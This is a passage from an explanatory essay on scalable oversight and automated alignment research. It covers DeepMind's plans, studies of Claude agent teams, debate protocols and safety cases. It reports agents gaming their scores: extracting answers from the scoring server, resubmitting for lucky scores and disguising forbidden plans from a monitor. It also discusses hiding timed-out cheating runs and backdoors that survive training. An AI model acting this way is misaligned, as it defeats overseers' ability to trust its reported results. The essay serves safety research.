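where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In other words, the ratio r = λ/β has to be above 1. Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024). Computer chess, which has the best data, gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so progress there would probably slow down. The median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is too optimistic in ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and too pessimistic in assuming that the number of chips stays fixed.

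The company's approach can tolerate fast progress more easily than sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, even if this happens very quickly. Developers could then test each safety method on current models and fix it before the next ones arrive. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who found that scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold, though that is a wide margin for deciding whether safeguards are ready.

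The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls the assumption unsafe. He expects some jumps, and expects AI behaviour to change abruptly when smooth improvement makes a new strategy workable. Shah and colleagues consider such thresholds the best argument against their assumption, but they think large jumps are rare. Even if large jumps are rare, abrupt changes in behaviour would be a problem for oversight, because a small improvement in predicting what raters check could let an agent start hiding its missing runs successfully.

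### AI doing safety research

If AI speeds up AI development, people will have little time to react to new dangers. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that AI will eventually have to speed up safety work considerably too. They support automating alignment research when this becomes feasible, but they contrast their approach with OpenAI's and describe automation as "a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". They write that developers could still adapt their approach to build an AI that can do safety research. One limitation they list is that the paper does not fully cover a future in which automated researchers develop and implement the safety measures.

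Google DeepMind's paper proposes using each generation of AI to judge the behaviour of the next. Mowshowitz infers that the company's core plan is to have more capable AI do its "alignment homework". The paper does not say this, and judging a model's behaviour is a narrower job than working out how to align it.

A Google DeepMind researcher has also rejected the homework description and compared using AI for alignment research to hiring. An employer wants the most competent people, but might hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, a risk the researcher considered more severe with AI. A reader accepted the comparison but replied that a company with no plan for really dangerous AI would end up relying heavily on AI help anyway.

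Google DeepMind is at least preparing to automate some alignment research. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside overview of the company's safety teams, lists both an amplified oversight team and an engineering group for automated alignment research.

### Combining human and AI raters

In December 2024, Google DeepMind described its experiments on helping human raters, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reported them in full. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers compared the raters' answers for 1,918 sentences with labels from high-quality human raters.

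They also built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used human ratings for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest.

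| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Individual raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, up from 71.3% unaided, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. For the cheating experiment, this suggests that an assistant should show the log next to the results and let the rater draw the conclusion. This can be harder to do for research, because the evidence a rater needs may come from an experiment that nobody has run.

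Most of the remaining errors were on sentences that people never judged. Judging by the figures, the best combination got about 167 sentences wrong, and the AI had decided about three-quarters of those with high confidence. If a laboratory sent raters only the experiments its AI was unsure about, the raters would never see the ones it was confidently wrong about.

The benefit of the AI's help also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided individual raters averaged 82.7% accuracy on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues note that practice may have contributed to the 91.3% result, because people from earlier rounds could take part. They also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy,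 which may have made the combination look slightly better than it was.

### What researchers cannot yet test

The fact-checking experiments needed correct answers for comparison, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI improves. Shah and colleagues describe similar difficulties with experiments on debate. Researchers can imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI by hiding information from the judge, but a future AI may also reason better and be more persuasive than people. Researchers can instead use a weaker model as the judge, but it may not follow arguments well enough to give a useful signal. The tasks also have to be too hard for ordinary RLHF to solve but easy enough for current models to learn.

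Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda with many open problems. A reader objected that they did not estimate how likely amplified oversight was to fail, or explain what the company would do if it did. A Google DeepMind researcher answered that the paper describes an approach, and that plans outside the AI safety community rarely include such estimates. This is a fair point about the word "plan", but it leaves both questions unanswered. Access controls and monitoring, the company's second line of defence, are a partial answer because they could limit what a misaligned agent can do. They would be less useful if the agent's only harmful act was to write a misleading experiment that people believed.

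### Changes by July 2026

Google DeepMind still favours debate. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into experiments on various forms of debate. The team had not published this work, so outsiders could not yet tell how well it was going.

Human raters have become a smaller part of Google DeepMind's work. Their modest advantage over AI alone had discouraged some of the team. Jain wanted to pursue the idea further, and in May 2026 he left the company. He co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in grants and pledges, to build judges that combine people and AI.

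Shah and Farquhar also describe a method for cases where the overseer cannot detect the problem, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Suppose the agent sets a short time limit early on so that the runs with the most cheating will time out and disappear from the results. Ordinary training could reward this choice because it leads to an impressive result. MONA rewards each step only for how good it looks to the overseer at the time, including any later benefits the overseer expects. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick whose benefit appears only at the end. It can still learn long plans whose value people can foresee, but it may not learn good plans whose value they cannot foresee.

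The larger change was a new area of work called Deep Alignment, which tries to improve the alignment of current Gemini models. The safety team used to avoid this work because it took a lot of effort and current models seemed poor guides to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think progress on current models will carry over to the models that greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They also want to prepare for the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive AI research themselves and would therefore already need to be aligned. They write that alignment tests that work even when a model is deceiving its developers would be hugely important but seem very intractable.

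## What have AI researchers achieved on alignment problems with a score?

In two studies published in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic had teams of Claude agents work for days on alignment problems that a computer could score. In both studies, the agents' best methods scored higher than the best human methods, though the people had less time or fewer attempts. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problems.

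### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Burns and colleagues had posed at OpenAI. They used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a newer student with four billion. Each model had to pick the better of two replies to a chat message. The agents had to train the student to do this as well as possible without any correct answers, using the teacher's unreliable choices and whatever the student had already learned. The models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours, which made the experiment practical.

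The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and exchanged code through shared storage. To test an idea, an agent sent the student's choices to a separate server, which checked them against the correct answers and sent back only the PGR.

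The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, to reach their PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers who reached 0.23 worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But a laboratory can buy more agent-hours much more easily than it can hire researchers.

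The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and keep the one that scored best on the same test questions, so some of the gain may come from luck.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR. In preliminary trials, requiring agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps worsened their results, because they ran full experiments before trying their ideas in smaller tests.

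### A method the agents found

Many of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One that reached a PGR of 0.68 has four steps:

1. The teacher labels every pair of replies and attaches a level of confidence to each label.
2. A program sorts the labels by confidence and sets the less confident half aside.
3. The student trains on the confident half, going through it twice.
4. The student then trains on all the labels, going through them three times with the learning rate halved, so that each example changes it less.

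The method assumes that the teacher makes fewer mistakes when it is confident. The student therefore learns a fairly reliable pattern first, and the smaller changes in the last step help keep the teacher's worse labels from overwriting it.

A more complicated method reached 0.93 by using a check that doesn't require correct answers. A student that picks reply A over reply B should still pick A when their order is reversed, so the method adjusted the student until its choices were confident and consistent.

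Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them. This supports the view of Leike, a co-author, that checking research is easier than doing it, but the scoring server had already done much of the checking. Wen and colleagues also expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

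### New tasks and a production model

To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers took two that had done well on chat and used them to train students to judge mathematics answers and computer programs. They could adjust the methods' settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

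The researchers then tried one method, which had reached 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones. It improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method needs the stronger model to have clear preferences of its own between replies, and the preferences the researchers obtained were too weak to correct many labels.

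Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models. It is still the study's only evidence about the kind of model Anthropic needs to align. They concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

### How the agents gamed the score

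Some of the features the agents exploited had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The agents also identified which programs came from the same AI model, because some models wrote more correct programs than others.

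Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could change a single prediction, see whether the PGR rose, and so learn the correct answer to that question. Agents also repeated the same training with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries. The researchers had also chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

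The shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on harder questions of the same kind, so a test on harder questions would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies agents that can read and modify the program that scores them, and points out that tasks scored this way measure research skill but also give agents an opportunity to cheat.

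### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the research literature for them. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

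The researchers measured success by the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gives honest answers to 60% of the questions on a deception benchmark before training and 84% afterwards, it has gained 24 of a possible 40 points, so the method has closed 60% of the headroom. The formula resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a fully supervised model.

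Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, so an agent could not do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none on the third, the ordinary average is still 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

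### Checks on the agents' work

Chen and colleagues blocked several of the ways agents had cheated in April. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not discover correct answers by changing one prediction at a time. Each failure also had a hidden benchmark. Its data was stored under a separate user account that the agents' programs had no permission to read, and the scoring program returned only overall numbers.

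Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, its reasons for choosing it, the data and the settings. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. In the cheating experiment described earlier, an agent dropped its timed-out runs. If a frozen paper had committed that agent to counting every run, a reviewer could have seen that it broke its own plan.

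One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before it could run. It rejected code that used benchmark questions, and code that trained the small model on answers from Claude or any other larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have made the small model behave better just by training it to imitate Claude. Another monitor compared the code with the frozen paper and rejected the method if the two differed, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. If the agent changed the code, the new version needed approval too.

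These checks are useful for any automated research because they save people from reconstructing what an agent did. But the agents and the monitors were the same model, so they may miss the same errors. The checks also cannot show whether a benchmark measures what people care about.

### Results on the ten failures

The agents made progress on every failure, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalize | Headroom closed |
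|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
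| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method did better than no training. The improvements carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents conversations meant to draw bad behaviour out of another, and a judge model rates the worst of it. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. This is good evidence that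 the agents had changed how the models behave, because Petri's scenarios were unlike the benchmarks and were not used to choose the methods.

However, higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in the audit. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method cut the score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner cut it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of these two failures, so they do not treat the pattern as established. If it is real, much of the agents' later work raised the benchmark score without improving much else.

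The trained models also lost some ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But the tests were short, and a method could pass unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points.

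The abstract of the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said the methods preserved general capability. The later version says they "largely" preserved it and drops "reliably" from the title.

### Larger models and a stronger Claude

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten safety problems at once. In two runs of a week each, teams of twelve agents trained open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters and used Petri to score them. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one.

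The main obstacle was that refusing more requests makes a model look safer. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any version that refused harmless requests clearly more often than the original model did. In the 32-billion run, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed this check. One of them scored 48 on safety, while the best version that passed every check scored less than 22. Without the check, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress while producing a less helpful model.

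The experiment closest to laboratories' plans used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

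This result is striking for so little data, but it does not show that Sonnet 5 did nearly as much as Anthropic's normal alignment training. The agent was optimizing the same kind of Petri score that the researchers used for the comparison, and the score covered only ten failures. Anthropic notes that the study left out others, such as political bias. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might need.

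### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper about at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

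The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some might have worked after a small correction. Chen and colleagues therefore do not consider this a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

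The agents' lead over humans on deception depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. The average human idea closed 20% of the headroom, while the agents averaged 85% across several runs. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

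The researchers also had agents run 30 searches that each started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early work more varied, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April study, separate starting points had helped a great deal. One reason for the difference may be that the August agents all had a survey of the literature to work from.

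The agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This was an efficient way to search, but a weakness in the published technique could affect nearly all of the agents' work. The agents' main advantage was that they could make many attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

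### The cheating that remained

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work and reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In 10, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a winning method, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

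The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to mention plans to cheat. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that optimizes harder for a high score could cherry-pick its best runs or interfere with the scoring.

Results from outside Anthropic suggest that agents cheat more when the score is noisy. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact, describes three projects. Each used a team of Claude agents, which typically produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. In one project, the agents were supposed to improve a blog post with new evidence, and AI judges scored the result. The judges gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so the agents began resubmitting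 it repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something else, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting.

The agents had to argue for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in advance, which the team thinks may have encouraged the cheating. But similar behaviour appeared in a more conventional project, which aimed to teach a model groups of related concepts. The researcher in charge knew the task well and reported that the project had gone smoothly, but one agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to benefit from random variation in the score. The team discovered this by copying agents' conversations partway through and asking the copies what they were trying to do. This worked because the copy answered candidly, which a deceptive model might not do.

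### Designing the tests

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Their finding that human ideas did not help the agents fits this view, though it applies only to problems for which people had already built good benchmarks.

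Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answers were right and that the questions produced the bad behaviour. They also excluded benchmarks that were already too easy for a model or so hard that a low score might reflect a lack of ability.

Further experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of tests matters. They gave one team a single prompt injection benchmark, and the team's best method closed 71% of the headroom on it. The same method closed 69% on the study's hidden benchmark, but only 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. If Chen and colleagues had relied on the hidden benchmark alone, they would have concluded that the method worked well in general.

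They then tried this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average to results on benchmarks their teams had not worked on. The researchers advise giving agents as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to a general improvement.

Some alignment failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are too new, too rare, or too minor in current models for anyone to have built one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single fix would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training that each method received in this study. Like Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research. They suggest training models to predict which failures the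 next generation will have and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

Agents may be able to do some of this work. In the most successful of Arcadia Impact's three projects, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that would survive further training. They reached the highest possible score on the official test almost at once, so they designed harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. When the team repeated the project, the agents again made their own tests. The researchers still had to verify the result, which was difficult because the agents' descriptions of their work had become increasingly hard to understand.

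## Can debate between AIs expose errors in AI-written research?

In a debate about an agent's research, the human judge would only have to understand the point the two AIs end up disagreeing about. Debate works best when that point is a fact somebody can look up, such as what a log contains. It is less useful when the AIs disagree about how much an experiment reveals about a future model.

### From a large claim to a small question

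*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which relies on library code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

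In a debate over an argument of 1,024 elementary steps, all of which have to be right, the judge needs to check only one. Alice defends the argument and Bob attacks it. As in the earlier count of primes, Bob says which half contains the mistake and the debate moves to that half, so the disputed part shrinks to 512 steps, then 256 and so on. After ten halvings, one step is left for the judge to check. If the argument is sound, that step will be sound whichever halves Bob picks, and he will lose. If the argument contains a mistake and Bob knows where it is, he can lead the judge to it.

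Some disputes about an AI-written experiment also shrink in this way. In the cheating experiment described earlier, an agent reported that a training method had cut cheating from 20% of runs to 5%, but it had left out the runs that hit the time limit. A debate might go as follows:

1. Alice claims that the method cut cheating to 5%.
2. Bob objects that the log lists 1,000 runs and the results cover only 800.
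3. Alice replies that the other 200 never finished, so they show nothing about cheating.
4. Bob answers that in 150 of them the model had already tampered with the tests before time ran out, and he lists those runs.
5. The judge opens some of the listed runs and checks.

If Bob is right, the model cheated in 190 of the 1,000 runs (5% of 800, plus 150), or 19%, so the method barely helped.

But the laboratory also wants to know whether the method will stop its next model from cheating. Bob might say that the tested model was much smaller than the next one, and Alice might reply that the method worked equally well at two sizes. They could split the dispute into whether the models are similar enough and whether the tasks are. Both questions still require a judgement of relevance, and dividing them further won't produce a question the judge can settle by looking up the answer. A weakness in one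 piece of evidence also only makes the conclusion less likely, whereas a wrong step invalidates a proof.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question. They doubt this holds for questions such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming, because experts may disagree on the answer. Dividing the work would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

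### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2018 theorem assumes perfect debaters, which would need unlimited computing power, and a judge who answers the final small question correctly. It does not show that training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues warned that training could be unsafe even if the finished debaters were aligned. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

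Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice claims that there are no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and a widely used form of encryption relies on this being infeasible. If he guessed at every halving of a 1,024-step argument with one mistake, he would find the mistake in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

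The same could happen with a long theoretical argument that a training method will keep a model honest. Bob might strongly suspect from experience with similar methods that the conclusion is false, but be unable to say which step fails. He would lose under the original rules, and training would reward Alice for making an argument too complicated for him to refute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. A debater defending a software change it wrote would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would lose much of the advantage of moving quickly to the disputed part.

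### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 method tries to keep that advantage by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can check directly. Alice is rewarded only if she got the direction right, and her reward grows with the size of Bob's error. The method also checks in each round whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave before.

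Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say that the original claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using not too much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth.

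The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by being unsure about many subclaims at once. Alice can be confident of winning with a true claim only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The method rejects unstable arguments, even though some are correct. The 1,024-step argument is unstable because a mistake in any step ruins it. By the paper's formula, getting a useful training signal would take on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, so debate would save no work compared with checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

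Their first proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version, which came out about a year after the original. Mistakes can last a long time even in mathematical proof, which is one of the most clearly defined tasks in alignment research.

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI agent that has carried out a social science project. Suppose everyone agrees that one of the project's assumptions is justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If a majority do not, the true number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of catching her if he picks one of the 66 at random, and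 about a 95% chance if he picks ten.

If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the assumption, one false claim among those 50 would be enough to overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The new rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is this delicate. Li and colleagues proved that their method gives honest debaters a winning strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. They also proved that no method can do substantially better for this class of problems if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers.

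### Combining uncertain judgements

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can recombine the parts of a safety assessment, because debate usually treats a claim as a deduction, in which the whole is true if all the parts are. But these parts are probabilities, such as the chance that a model answers certain questions honestly given the results of one study. How to combine them depends on how they are related, as with the ten reassuring studies that shared an assumption.

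For example, suppose an argument has ten parts, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true depends on how the parts are related. It is 35% if they are independent, 90% if they are either all true or all false, and zero if exactly one is false.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers this, because Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which distinguishes the three cases. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, and the proof's bound on Bob's computation grows even faster. The guarantee is therefore practical only for a few subclaims at a time. A laboratory could divide thousands of studies into small groups, but many of the groups might depend on the same doubtful assumption.

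The debaters also need to agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the overall conclusion. With the 99 papers, the rule is a majority vote. But all 66 supporting papers might assume that models cannot recognize tests. Unless Bob or the judge noticed this assumption, they would find nothing wrong with any single paper, and the debate would uphold a conclusion that could be false. Adding the assumption as another subclaim would make the argument only slightly more sensitive (from about 4 to about 5 on Li and colleagues' scale), but somebody would first have to think of it. Bowkis and colleagues call for new methods of handling related uncertainties, and for tests of whether those methods help non-experts.

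### A safety case for an AI researcher

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a laboratory would have to show before relying on debate. Three of its four authors later worked with Bowkis on the objection about recombining evidence. The paper's example is an AI that does research, including alignment research, inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper, having done work that would take people one to two weeks. The staff then reset the data centre. A second copy of the AI advises researchers but cannot run code, and it would need a similar argument of its own.

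The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What the laboratory would have to show |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate well | A proof that good debaters can exist with realistic computing power; signs that training has levelled off; evidence that the agent did not avoid rewarding strategies to keep training from reinforcing them |
| A good debater gives mostly correct answers | A proof that debate gives nearly the same results as examining every possible argument and counterargument; evidence that such an examination would find the truth, despite judges' errors |
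| The agent will not become much less accurate in use | Continued training on debates about its actual work, with updates frequent enough to correct changes in its behaviour |
| The laboratory can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions successful sabotage requires; a calculation that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the next reset |

Nobody yet knows how to provide some of this evidence. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap in the first claim. For the second claim, they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, because debaters can learn to exploit biases that judges share. Debaters could also change the meaning of a word between subclaims. For example, "cheating" might mean altering the tests in one subclaim and taking any shortcut in another, and a judge who saw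 only one subclaim would not notice. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, but some other forms of debate do.

The last claim depends heavily on how much damage one error can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 500 actions between resets and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage is less than one in a million if it requires 20 bad actions, but over 99% if it requires only one. The agent in the cheating experiment made its method look successful with a single decision about which runs to count.

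Buhl and colleagues therefore add a check on the finished paper. Another version of the agent debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the laboratory uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. They acknowledge that this may miss statements that are true but misleading. The 5% figure, for example, is true of the runs it covers. They also propose asking whether the paper is informative about the original question. This might expose the omission, but it again requires judging what is relevant.

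Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 critique of alignment safety cases, objects that alignment researchers tend to produce a justification after development, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to this sketch, because the sketch's claims would determine how the laboratory trains and uses the agent.

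### Experiments with less informed judges

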